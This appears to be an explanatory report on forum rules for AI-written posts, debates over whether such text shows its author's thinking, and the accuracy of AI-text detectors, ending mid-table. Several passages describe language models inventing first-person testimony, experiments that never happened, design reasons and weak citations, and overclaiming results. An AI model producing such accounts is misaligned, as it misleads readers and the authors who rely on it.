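Several established authors objected that a single label covers very different amounts of human work. Someone who spends 30 minutes dictating an argument and correcting the model's version would get the same block as someone who typed one line into a chatbot. Neel Nanda, who drafts by dictation, thought the definition covered several of Nanda's own widely read posts, and suggested a tag with a range of options for how much AI contributed. A moderator answered that a "50% AI" tag would hardly help, because readers still wouldn't know which expressions of surprise or doubt were the author's. The moderators accept that the blocks fit mixed writing badly. They suggested labelling such text "LLM+Human" and were considering ways to show the prompt and the amount of human editing.

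The moderators said Nanda's posts were fine because the detector would not have flagged any of them and they didn't read like AI text. Critics concluded that the real rule is to allow any post that gets past the detector and the moderators' instincts, or that well-known authors get a more lenient rule. The critics have a point, because the written rule is about how an author produced a text, but moderators mostly see only the finished text and have to judge by that. This gives an advantage to authors who are good at removing the traces of AI, regardless of how much of the thinking was theirs.

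Nanda also proposed a simpler standard, under which authors could skip the label if they stood by the content as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the standard behind the rule, but didn't trust people to apply it, because new users often vouched for worthless text this way and high-karma users misjudged their text less often, but still too often. Authors who want an exemption can instead message the moderators before publishing to ask for a second opinion.

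One commenter's experience supports the moderators on this, though it is a single case. The commenter was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, dictating each one and having Claude clean up the transcript. They had checked the text and sincerely believed it was as good as their normal writing. They later reported that the transcripts were basically useless on rereading and that they were rewriting everything by hand. They blamed Claude less than their own dictation, which had not been detailed enough to explain complicated ideas.

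Other critics worried that the rule relies on honesty. If careful people obey it and write more slowly while careless people ignore it, careless people will write a growing share of the forum's posts. The moderators answer that they also use the detector and human review, so they don't rely on self-report alone. How well this works depends on how accurate the detector is and how hard people try to evade it.

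One critic suggested measuring effort directly by recording how long an author edits a draft on the site. Freelancers who spent longer editing tended to get better results in a study by Cui and colleagues, and a forum, unlike an employer, could observe editing time. But many people write in other programs, and if a forum rewarded editing time, authors would probably inflate it, which they could do by leaving a draft open.

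The most serious objection for alignment is that the rules may shut out good research. A user who wanted people to experiment with AI-run alignment research complained that authors would have to do good work and then persuade readers to open a post labeled as AI. The user saw little reason to spend months carefully guiding a model if the result would be grouped with careless AI text. The user counted about twelve manual rejections for AI writing in six months, under 1% of the number of accepted posts, and would have tolerated far more AI posts to find the useful ones. But that count excludes automatic rejections, which were the vast majority.

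The moderator replied that authors are free to use models for the research itself, and was sure that models had done a large share of the work behind researcher Ryan Greenblatt's latest empirical study on the site. In early 2026 the moderator didn't think models could produce alignment research on their own, and expected them to do so first inside AI companies, whose staff have little trouble finding readers. That judgement will need revisiting as models improve. In the earlier exchange about the dozen daily submissions, a moderator had expected that LessWrong would have to make a big change to how it treats AI writing within a year or two.

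### The EA Forum: disclose it and let readers decide

The EA Forum's rules are more relaxed. Its guide to norms lets authors use AI to help them write, but they must say so at the top of the post if AI-generated text makes up more than 10% of the final version. An author of a 2,000-word post could include 200 words by a model, perhaps two paragraphs, without mentioning it. On LessWrong, both paragraphs would need a block. The EA Forum also allows bots, which post without direct human involvement, as long as their usernames include "(bot)". Moderators ban bots that post spam or poor-quality text.

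The EA Forum uses Pangram, an AI-text detector, to mark posts as AI-generated, so it doesn't depend entirely on authors to disclose AI use. Ideally, readers see the mark before they start reading. One daily reader complained that it didn't appear in the list of all posts, where one day's 15 to 20 new entries mostly had long, vague titles and often came from brand-new accounts. The reader wanted the Forum to delete the marked posts, or at least show the mark in the list. The reader sympathized with newcomers, whose work they wanted to find and upvote, and said AI posts were drowning them out.

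The mark does not by itself hide a post. Staff sometimes move a poor post from the Frontpage to a category called Personal Blog. Readers with default settings then don't see it on the Frontpage, but it stays in the full list of posts and on the author's profile. Low-quality AI text can be a reason for the move, but staff decide case by case. The Forum also limits how often people with low karma or heavily downvoted recent posts can contribute. It adopted these automatic limits from LessWrong partly because new users were posting so much weak AI text. A first post generally stays off the Frontpage until an administrator has checked it for spam and breaches of the norms, a much less demanding check than LessWrong's.

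Authors who disagree with a moderation decision can appeal through a form, anonymously if they like, and can also appeal on somebody else's behalf. An author whose post was mistakenly given an AI label would presumably use the same form. The staff plan to have someone outside the moderation team review every appeal.

The leader of the team that runs the EA Forum gave an example of a good use of AI that a ban on AI text would have excluded: two authors spoke their detailed thoughts on animal welfare technology into a model, which turned them into a high-quality post that might otherwise never have existed. A staff member who was drafting new rules took a similar view, that it doesn't matter who or what wrote a post if it is good and contains valuable ideas.

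The same staff member didn't want to ignore AI text either, because readers, including the staff member, tend to stop reading when they recognise it. Because so much of it is overlong and has few ideas, they don't read on to find out whether a particular post is an exception. The staff member thought many AI-written posts would have been better as the bullet points that the author gave the model. The difficult cases are posts with worthwhile ideas in AI prose that is tiring to read.

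Forum users disagree about how much AI text is acceptable. Laing (2026) polled them in *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, and the comments ranged from rejecting even one AI-written sentence to accepting entirely AI-written posts. Laing chose about 30%, roughly the point where an author's distinctive voice starts to fade. Michael St Jules leaned towards allowing fully AI-written posts and seeing what happened, since votes and posting limits might be enough to contain the bad ones. Another user suggested that if the AI's text is longer than the prompt, the extra words are fluff.

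Laing preferred human writing but also described a French Canadian who used to be too nervous to post in English. This person now lists the arguments in bullet points, has a model draft the post, and then corrects the draft, because the model often changes the arguments slightly. On LessWrong, the whole post would have to go in an AI-content block. The commenters in Laing's thread chose to take part, so their views don't show what the average user thinks, but they do show that an AI label will put off some readers completely and not bother others. There is no reason to expect mentors and hiring managers to agree more.

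### What an assessor can infer from a published post

An unlabelled first post on LessWrong from after March 2026 has passed both an AI-text detector and a moderator. The assessor can infer that somebody familiar with the site found its point clear enough and its reasoning acceptable. This has some value, but moderation isn't a careful review. When moderators spent at most 15 minutes a day rejecting a dozen AI posts, they spent little more than a minute on each.

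An established author's posts go live without that human check, so only the detector screens them before publication. A newcomer's first post may therefore have had more scrutiny beforehand than the same person's tenth, but the tenth will usually have more karma and comments, which show the assessor how readers responded.

LessWrong enforced its rule so unevenly on established users between March 2025 and March 2026 that the lack of a label on one of their posts from that period is almost no evidence of whether AI helped write it.

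A forum filter that misses some AI-written posts can still restore part of the value that polished posts have lost as evidence. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, AI raised the number of polished posts from 20 to 56 and cut the share by strong authors from 60% to 29%. Of the 36 extra posts, 4 came from strong candidates and 32 from weak ones. If a filter removes three-quarters of the extra posts and none of the original 20, 13 posts by strong authors and 16 by weak ones remain, and the share by strong authors rises to 45%. If it removes only half of the extra posts, the share is 37%. Both figures are optimistic, because some strong authors who could write unaided now draft with AI as well, and the filter will remove some of their posts too.

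Readers can infer less from the EA Forum's filter. If a post has no AI label, either AI wrote at most 10% of it, or AI wrote more but the author didn't disclose it and Pangram missed it. The administrator's check for spam and rule-breaking provides little evidence of how well the author reasons.

Neither forum's filter shows whose ideas a post contains. LessWrong's rules let an author get the thesis, arguments and examples from a model, write them up in their own words and publish without a label. The EA Forum's 10% limit also applies only to text. Mentors read posts mainly for the reasoning, but the rules give them less assurance about who came up with it than about who wrote the text, so they have to ask the author where an argument came from.

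An AI label isn't evidence of poor thinking. The author may have spent hours on the ideas and used a model for the English, and has been open about using it. An assessor who discards every labelled post will lose some good candidates and give the rest a reason to hide their AI use. It would be better to read the unlabelled parts of a LessWrong post as the author's own writing, and to ask the author of a labelled EA Forum post what the model contributed.

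LessWrong's moderators announced the wider automatic rejection for posts and did not mention comments, so an author's replies to critics may not have gone through the same filter. Those replies would otherwise be some of the best evidence of the author's thinking.

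## Does AI-written text still tell us what its author thinks?

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that readers value a sentence largely because a person stands behind it, and that nobody stands behind a sentence from a language model. If that's right, an AI-written post is poor evidence of its author's thinking even when everything in it is correct. LessWrong's moderators drew much of the reasoning for their labelling rule from this essay.

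The argument has four steps:

1. Readers care about the thinking that produced a text, often more than about the text itself.
2. As of 2025, a language model's text doesn't have that kind of thinking behind it.
3. So the text can't do for readers what a person's writing does.
4. So nobody should share it as though a person had written it, or read it that way.

TsviBT expects anyone who asserts a claim to believe it for good reasons, think it relevant to the conversation, and be willing to explain their terms and keep thinking if asked. They also stake some of their reputation, because readers remember who was right about what and rely on that memory when they are short of time. An author who turns out to be wrong can admit a mistake, but can't fairly say that the text was only AI output and nobody should have taken it seriously.

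Readers also need to know where a claim came from. In the essay's example, Carol calls Alice a liar, Bob calls Alice a cheat, and David concludes that people should shun Alice. If Carol and Bob were both relying on Eve, David has only one source instead of two. A mentor has the same problem when two applicants raise the same objection to a popular method, because both may have gotten it from Claude instead of noticing the weakness themselves.

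### Why identical texts can deserve different responses

TsviBT argues that the right way to interpret a text, and to deal with whoever published it, depends on how the text came about. On this view, what two people were thinking can matter even if they publish the same words and a reader sees only the text.

In *virtual comments*, Gwern describes how a model imitating Gwern might reply to a post about some technique by claiming to have tried it over 100 times without success. The comment would be very valuable if Gwern had really done this, but the model would be describing trials that never happened.

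In the discussion under the essay, TsviBT mentioned the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. If the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host opened a door at random and happened to reveal a goat, switching wins half the time. The contestant sees the same thing in both games, and has to know how the host chose the door to work out the odds.

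The same goes for a blog post. Suppose a post points out a real flaw in a popular experimental method. Without AI, 10% of strong candidates and 1% of weak ones would have found the flaw, so a strong candidate is 10 times as likely as a weak one to write the post. Now suppose half the candidates in each group ask a model that always finds the flaw. About 55% of the strong candidates and 50.5% of the weak ones can then write the post, and the ratio drops to about 1.1. The post is still useful to anyone who uses the method, but a mentor can learn almost nothing from it about whether its author is a strong candidate.

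### A useful post may say little about its author

Many readers rejected the first step of TsviBT's argument, because they often read to learn about the world and don't care about the writer. One imagined two posts. The first contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and anyone can check it. The second contains Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, collected in interviews. If a model turned out to have written both posts, the number would still disprove the conjecture, but the accounts would be worthless as evidence of the abuses.

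Another commenter said they would happily read some texts from a future model, such as forecasts from a model with a better record than human experts, or a write-up of raw results that taught readers more than the researcher's own version. But they made an exception for reading to evaluate a person, such as a job candidate. Mentors read applications for that purpose, so even this critic mostly agrees with TsviBT about applications.

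People often confuse whether a post is true and useful with what it shows about the person who published it. Forum readers care most about the first, while mentors and funders care most about the second.

A dispute over a LessWrong post about solar storms shows how easily people confuse whether a post is accurate with what it reveals about its author's thinking. The site's moderators had featured the post, whose author used AI in the research, and an expert later judged its plasma physics mostly wrong. In the discussion under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a moderator tentatively accepted that the post had more errors than they would have wanted, but thought that most complaints about the use of AI in the research missed the point. That's reasonable for someone who wants to know about solar storms, since a false statement is equally false whoever came up with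 it. But the source of the error matters a lot to someone considering hiring the author, because it could mean that the author misunderstood some physics or that they copied a model's mistake without checking it.

### Whether models have minds

The second step, about what models lack, drew the angriest replies. TsviBT wrote that there is no mind behind AI text that investigates or corrects itself. One critic answered that GPT-5 visibly wrote code, looked things up and fixed its own errors when given a hard enough science task. TsviBT replied that models may well have whatever mental states they need for grammar and facts, but lack the deeper ones that create new concepts. Models have improved a lot since, so an argument that depends on this step needs rechecking with every release.

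The moderators' version of the objection applies even if a model has beliefs and expresses them sincerely. They think it is enough that someone else produced the text. The beliefs would still be the model's, and an author who publishes them unlabelled misinforms readers as a plagiarist does. One of TsviBT's readers pointed out that nearly the same objection applies to hiring a human ghostwriter to expand a rough draft. Ghostwriters have minds, but they cost too much for the problem to have come up often.

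*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* lets an AI agent publish without a human collaborator if it has little-known information and a thought-through belief that publishing would substantially improve humanity's prospects. One user wanted to go further and give models their own accounts, which would gain and lose karma like anyone else's. This would partly address TsviBT's complaint, since readers could learn which models to trust. But a mentor reading such a post would learn about the model rather than the job applicant.

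Raemon, another moderator, cares less about false statements of belief. Raemon thinks an author who publishes a sentence implicitly vouches for it as interesting and as a worthwhile part of the wider conversation, whether or not it's the author's opinion. An author who leaves in three paragraphs of accurate AI-written background hasn't lied, but has told readers that the paragraphs deserve their time. This version of the argument may be the most relevant to research taste, because what a researcher includes and leaves out is some of the best evidence of what they think matters, and in a model's draft those choices aren't the researcher's own.

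### Can an author adopt a model's words?

TsviBT's conclusion treats AI text as one category, but AI help can range from suggesting a synonym to writing a whole essay. One commenter, who admitted that Claude had tightened the comment, thought that most serious users were somewhere in between. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more an author changes a model's text. Even unchanged text is some evidence of the author's thinking if they checked it so carefully that they would have changed any of a dozen points had it been wrong, but to a reader it looks the same as text that nobody checked.

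TsviBT also doubts that careful authors would leave AI-written text unedited. If the text contains something surprising, TsviBT argues, authors who haven't investigated it don't know enough to publish it, and those who have could write something better themselves. TsviBT sees little reason to publish text that contains nothing surprising. Another reader objected that authors who have investigated a topic can't necessarily write better text, because making text readable is a separate skill that not everybody has. That seems right, and it matters for applicants who have done the work but write badly.

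An author could in principle endorse every sentence of an AI-written post, as a former employer can endorse a reference that a model drafted. But such an endorsement is easy to write. In its July update, the EA Forum (2026) reported that low-effort AI posts had opened with disclosures claiming that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. In Spence's terms, a weak candidate can make such a claim as easily as a strong one, unless somebody checks it and the author has a reputation to lose. A former employer usually has such a reputation, but a newcomer publishing a first post has hardly any.

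Authors can also sincerely endorse a text and be wrong about it. One LessWrong user had Claude clean up a long series of dictated posts and later found them useless. The user explained that they had read the transcripts as an explanation for themselves three months earlier. The posts made sense to that reader, but almost anyone else would have got lost. Even when a model only edits finished prose, it can change the claims by adding qualifiers and swapping words. The moderators think authors miss these changes because they don't read AI prose attentively.

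Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, follows a rule that is easier to apply. Willison personally writes any text that expresses opinions or uses "I". A model may draft software documentation, but Willison removes any claim that the design is meant to make the code easier to maintain, because the model has invented that reason. An alignment researcher could similarly let a model explain how to run the code, and personally write why they chose the experiment and how far they trust the result.

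### Clear prose without a clear idea

TsviBT's argument is about what authors owe their readers, while Justis Mills's *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026) is more concerned with what readers can infer. When people try to write about something they don't understand, the prose is a mess until they have sorted out the underlying idea. Mills, an editor, therefore took clear prose as a sign of a refined thought.

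According to Mills, a model breaks the link between a post and its author's thinking in several ways. It will write up a vague idea clearly. If the author asks for citations and no good ones exist, it finds poor ones and presents them with authority. If the author asks it to criticize a muddled argument, it makes up objections, and the author adds hedges to deal with them. The finished post has sources and caveats, which readers normally take as signs of care, even though no careful thought went into it.

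Mills was tempted to use AI-written text too, while revising an academic paper's abstract to satisfy its reviewers. Mills asked Claude for a new version, and it looked good. Mills rewrote it from scratch anyway, and only then noticed that Claude had included unnecessary material and emphasised things that weren't very important. Claude then read Mills's version and raised two small points, one of which Mills accepted. Mills doesn't object to asking a model for criticism or sources, but thinks anyone whose thinking has become clear can write the text themselves.

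In the best reply, a commenter questioned Mills's claim that attentive readers will recognise AI prose. Readers who notice only the bad examples will keep believing that AI prose is bad and easy to spot, because nobody tells them about the good examples they missed. The commenter compared them to people who were sure they could hear the difference between MP3s and uncompressed music. When an MP3 sounded fine to these people, they assumed it was uncompressed, so they never discovered their mistake. Only blind tests would show whether readers can recognise AI prose.

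This is a fair criticism of Mills's advice to authors, whose use of AI may go unnoticed more often than Mills thinks. But it makes matters worse for assessors, because a mentor who can't recognise AI prose will keep treating it as a sign of the applicant's clear thinking, even when the clarity came from Claude.

Other replies were about which documents and which writers the advice fits:

- One user happily lets Claude write technical specifications, where only the decisions matter, but not essays. The same user would let Claude write research papers, to which somebody replied that Claude tends to overclaim results.
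- A scientist who isn't a native speaker wrote that journals reject broken English and that it makes its author sound stupid. Almost all the PhD application letters this scientist sees from non-native speakers are now in the same AI officialese. The readers ignore the style, since it tells them nothing, but a letter written well in a human style stands out.
- Stafiniak (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, named Claude as co-author of the reply. The two agree that writing with a model can go wrong, but argue that Mills picked the wrong dangers and that some forms of the practice are worth defending.

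Mills also accepted a limit to the original claim. An unclear idea almost always reads as a mess, but a clear idea can too, because writing is hard and the reader may lack the background.

### Four hard cases

LessWrong's rule says what needs a label, but the label doesn't always go where a mentor would want it.

| Case | Who chose the words | Who supplied the ideas | Label needed on LessWrong? |
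|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated draft that a model cleans up and the author edits | Mostly the author | The author | Not if the clean-up is light |
| Human outline with AI prose | The model | Mostly the author | Yes |
| AI argument that the author writes up by hand | The author | The model | No |
| Draft that the author can't defend | Could be either | Could be either | Depends on who wrote the words |

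Nanda often dictates a complete rough draft of a post, then gives Google's Gemini the recording, samples of earlier posts and instructions to preserve Nanda's voice. Nanda edits the result. Gemini does more than delete the "um"s, because Nanda rewords things while speaking, changes direction, returns to earlier points and leaves reminders. The four posts Nanda cited when objecting to the label, including the guide for newcomers to interpretability, all scored zero on LessWrong's detector.

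These posts are good evidence of what Nanda thinks because Nanda dictated the arguments before the model worked on them, cuts any false testimony the model adds, and has a reputation that a careless claim would damage. The detector's score of zero isn't a reason, because the detector judged only how the wording looked. A newcomer could use the same method and get the same score, but a mentor would have no way of knowing about the half-hour of dictation, so it would be sensible for the newcomer to keep the recording.

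Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave Claude a detailed outline and an earlier draft with a different structure, and Claude wrote much of the resulting post. LessWrong's moderators featured it. One reader then worried that Claude had made up some of the first-person statements, such as a line about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. Shlegeris published the original draft, which contained the two personal statements that had worried the reader, word for word.

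Checking the arguments is harder than checking the anecdotes. LessWrong's Habryka warns that a model turning a draft into prose adds many small claims through its qualifiers and connecting words. Suppose an outline says "removed this component; model lied less", and the writing model turns this into a claim that the AI lied less *because* the researcher removed the component. If the author never considered whether the removal had made the AI worse at everything, then "because", the most important word in the sentence, is the writing model's inference. An assessor who reads the outline alongside the post can see which inferences the author made.

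If an author asks a model for the best objection to a paper, likes the answer and explains it in their own words, LessWrong doesn't require them to label it. Its rule covers who wrote the words more than where the ideas came from. One commenter objected that they cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts and arguments than about who phrased them, and suggested flagging any AI-supplied facts that nobody had checked. Another answered that relying on a careless model is much like relying on a bad website, and that in both cases the author is at fault for not checking.

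The rule makes sense for testimony. TsviBT finds that writing always brings up new thoughts, so an author who works through the objection in their own words may well come to understand it, believe it and be ready to answer for it. The post then truthfully reports what the author thinks, but it doesn't show that the author can *find* objections, a different skill that mentors badly want. Researchers have always got ideas from supervisors and colleagues, and they usually credit them. A sentence saying what the model contributed would serve the same purpose.

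The moderators imagine asking an author why they are so confident in a claim, and the author replying that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't that confident. Such a post fails as evidence of what its author thinks, no matter who wrote it. A co-author might have added the sentence, or the author might have written it in a hurry and never thought about it again. An author's inability to defend a claim is therefore strong evidence that they don't understand or believe it, but only weak evidence that they used AI.

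An author who can defend every line of a post may still have started from a model's draft, because a week of studying an AI-written post can be enough to learn how to defend it. A mentor might be glad to have a student who learns that fast, but this doesn't show that the student could have produced the argument. To find that out, the mentor has to ask about things that aren't in the draft. TsviBT's follow-up questions are a good start: which possibilities did you consider and discard, what still confuses you, and which part are you least sure of? Someone who only studied the draft will have to make up answers that someone who worked out the argument would usually have ready.

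## What the Pangram detector can and cannot show

A mentor who has no time to question every applicant can at least run their essays through an AI-text detector such as Pangram, a commercial service that the EA Forum uses. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* analyses Pangram's scores for the summer 2026 applications. Pangram is very good at recognising text written entirely by a language model, but this is of limited use to a mentor who mainly wants to know who did the thinking.

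### How Pangram arrives at a score

Pangram is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. According to the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the company has a language model write a "mirror" of a human-written text, with closely matching content. If the original is a complaint about a hotel, so is the mirror. The program therefore can't rely on subject matter and has to learn how people and models write differently about the same thing. Most examples are easy to classify, so the company runs the partly trained program over a large pool of human writing and picks out the texts it wrongly marks as AI-written. Models then write mirrors of those texts, and the company trains the program again on the harder examples.

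The program has only the finished text to go on. It has no access to the author's notes, earlier drafts or prompts.

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, explained Pangram's score after screening submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. By default, Pangram cuts a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags any window above 0.75, and the document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 70% means that Pangram flagged 70% of the windows, though it is easy to misread as a 70% chance that a model wrote the text. In a sample result in Pangram's *Inference API*, a document with a score of 0.70 has ten segments, seven labelled AI-generated, two AI-assisted and one human.

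A score of 100% doesn't mean that a model wrote every word, since a flagged window of text may include human sentences. A 300-word application answer usually fits into a single window, so its score will mostly be 0% or 100% and won't show how much of the answer a model wrote. Window size also affects the scores of long texts. When the NeurIPS chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, although the papers hadn't changed.

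### How often Pangram is wrong

A detector can flag a human text (a false positive) or miss an AI text. Three tests measured both errors.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including blogs, news, novels and reviews, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three newer models in June 2026, using passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists as the human texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, pooled 24 public datasets. One of the paper's co-authors works for Pangram.

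| Test | Typical length | Models that wrote the AI texts | Human texts flagged by Pangram | AI texts missed by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Averages from 80 words (product reviews) to 967 (novels) | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3% to 2.7%, depending on the model |
| Epoch AI | About 500 words | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 495 | 0% with a simple prompt, 10% when imitating an author |
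| Desai and colleagues | Average of 751 words | Many, from the 24 datasets | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% could plausibly make no errors on 495 passages, so the larger samples matter. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should have contained almost no AI text, and it flagged two, or about one in 10,000. The company reports a rate of about one in 24,000 for this version, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

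Users can trade missed AI text for false positives, or the reverse, by moving the cutoff. In Jabarian and Imas's test, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 reduced the share of Gemini's texts that Pangram missed from 3.8% to 1.4%, and raised the false positive rate from zero to 0.1%. Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding how many false accusations are tolerable, then comparing how much AI text each detector catches.

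Pangram's bigger weakness is missing AI text, especially in technical writing. In Epoch AI's test, it missed 4% of the imitated blog passages but 25% of the scientific ones. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had models rewrite passages of maths-heavy research papers. On text extracted from the PDFs, Pangram 4 caught 69% of the ordinary paragraphs that leading models wrote but only 32% of the proofs. The cutoff was partly responsible because it was cautious, and when Huang and colleagues loosened it to allow one false positive per 1,000 passages, Pangram caught 87% of the paragraphs and 66% of the proofs. The company warns in its notes on version 3.3 that dense equations, bullet points and reference lists are more prone to false positives. It therefore recommends the detector for long prose in full sentences, and many alignment posts are not written that way.

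Pangram can also be less reliable on new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested it on 100 abstracts written by GPT 5.4 shortly after that model's release, and Pangram rated 66% of them fully human. The paper reports that accuracy rose considerably after the company updated the detector in May 2026. Pangram may therefore miss an applicant who used a model released last week, though it would catch one who used last year's. Some rewriting also defeats detection, so a score of zero does not prove that a person wrote the text.

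Mentors may not need a specialised detector for much longer. Desai and colleagues gave general-purpose models a simple prompt, and Gemini 4 Carbon caught as much AI text as Pangram while wrongly flagging one human document in 9,687. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's list price. The models' verdicts also come with explanations, but these need checking. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before 2022 as proof that a text was human. On AI prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy about who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it used that reasoning.

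### A thousand applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 30% of the applications are AI-written, and the detector catches 95% of those. It then flags 285 of the 300 AI-written applications and misses 15. The number of applicants it wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate for the 700 human-written applications.

| | False-positive rate of 0.5% | False-positive rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written applications flagged | 285 | 285 |
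| Human-written applications flagged | 3.5 | 35 |
| Innocent share of everyone flagged | 1.2% | 10.9% |

If the false positive rate is 0.5%, about one in 82 flagged applicants has been wrongly flagged. At 5%, it is one in nine, and a programme that automatically rejected everyone flagged would wrongly turn away 35 people. Pangram's rate was far below 5% in the tests above, but other detectors' rates may not be. Originality.ai, a competitor, flagged 4% of the human-written passages in Epoch AI's test, including 10% of the human-written fiction passages.

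The share of flagged applicants who are innocent also depends on how many applicants use AI. If 50 of 1,000 applications are AI-written, the detector catches 47.5 of them on average. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 47.5 of the 950 human-written ones, so half the flagged applicants are innocent.

Honest applicants are more likely to be wrongly flagged when a form has several questions. If each applicant writes five answers, the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human answers, and the errors are independent, about 2.5% of honest applicants will have at least one answer flagged. That's about 17 out of 700 honest applicants, compared with three or four if each submits a single text.

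### Can readers tell without a detector?

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested paid readers on non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by journalists and half by models. Without being told the source, the readers judged whether a person or a model had written each article and explained why.

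Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but mistook 52% of the human ones for AI. This was close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They tended to be suspicious of fancy words and a neutral tone. Five other readers frequently used models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They knew which words models overused, and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

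But a mentor is usually one reader, not a panel of five. One of the experienced readers caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model at the time. Another wrongly accused 30% of the human authors in one batch. AI safety mentors are probably more like the experienced readers than the inexperienced ones, since many of them work with models every day. But they would have to learn how each new model writes.

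Admissions officers fall somewhere in between. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five officers at an American master's programme to judge up to 100 essays each. Their AUC was 0.70, which means that, given one AI essay and one human essay, they would be more suspicious of the AI one about 70% of the time. The researchers used a detector, GPTZero, to determine which essays were AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for the essays' quality and GPTZero's classification. An applicant whose own writing sounds like AI can therefore lose marks even if nobody runs a detector.

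### When a model edited a person's draft

Most of these tests compare entirely human texts with entirely AI-written ones, but many applicants write a draft and ask a model to improve it. Since December 2025, Pangram (2025) has had separate labels for lightly and moderately AI-assisted text, alongside its labels for fully human and fully AI-generated text.

The evidence conflicts on how well detectors handle human writing that a model has edited. The NeurIPS chairs took ten 100-word samples from papers published before ChatGPT and had a model edit them. Pangram flagged none of the versions with edits that the conference permitted, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, even where the wording had changed a lot. But *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged 55% of student essays after a model had made minor corrections, and 94% after a model had rewritten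 them without changing their content.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from what counts as a flag, since Rajendhran and colleagues had to reduce Pangram's three labels to two. Researchers also disagree about which texts count as AI prose. Some of the datasets that Desai and colleagues pooled include any human text that has passed through a model, even with edits that changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the changes pass a threshold. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on such texts because an apparent mistake might only be a difference in definition.

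AI editing is also harder to recognise in principle. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no stable set of stylistic features across AI-edited texts, though some words are signs of AI editing ("notably" was 27 times as common as in human writing). AI drafts edited by a person mostly still look like AI. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited AI-written abstracts, and Pangram stopped classing them as AI in only 18% to 23% of cases.

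A mentor trying to judge an applicant's reasoning needs to know what the model did to such a text, and a "mixed" label doesn't show this. The model may have fixed the commas, reworded clumsy sentences or supplied the missing argument, and only the last of these should worry the mentor. The label is also less reliable. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero and Pangram both falsely flagged many more admissions essays from before ChatGPT when "mixed" counted as AI use, so a mentor shouldn't treat the label as partial proof of AI use.

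### People writing in a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues published *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Some detectors measure how surprising a text's word choices are, and Epoch AI says GPTZero is one of them. A detector that relied heavily on this measure could easily flag a learner's writing as AI-generated because its vocabulary is plain.

Newer detectors seem much improved. On essays from before ChatGPT, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. At its strictest setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from only 0.8% of all applicants. Pangram did so for 0.3%. They were applying to a competitive American programme, so the result may not hold for weaker writers. Pangram says it has reduced false positives on non-native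 English, but it also reports a slight increase for human text run through Google Translate. MATS warns that people who edit their English with ChatGPT or Grammarly are especially likely to be flagged for text they wrote themselves.

Even if a detector made no mistakes, a penalty for AI text would fall more heavily on international applicants. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 69% of them submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. The second-language writer who complained about LessWrong's standards also had a point. A native speaker can often write polished English that doesn't sound like an AI, while a second-language writer may need a model to get the polish. Assessors could instead stop demanding polish and tell applicants that rough English won't count against them.

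### Whose words and whose ideas

In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The paper's opinion editor said that what mattered was whether the piece reflected its author's original argument, and that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. But the editor offered no notes or chat logs to show where the argument had come from, and Pangram's result couldn't show that either.

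Rajendhran and colleagues, who recount this episode, built a detector for ideas. Their program, IdeaLens, reduces a document to an outline of its claims and their order, removing as much of the original wording as possible, and estimates whether a person or a model came up with the content. They compared it with Pangram on texts whose words and ideas had different sources:

| Text | Flagged by Pangram 4 | Flagged by IdeaLens |
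|---|---|---|
| AI prose written from a full outline of a human text | 92% | 7% |
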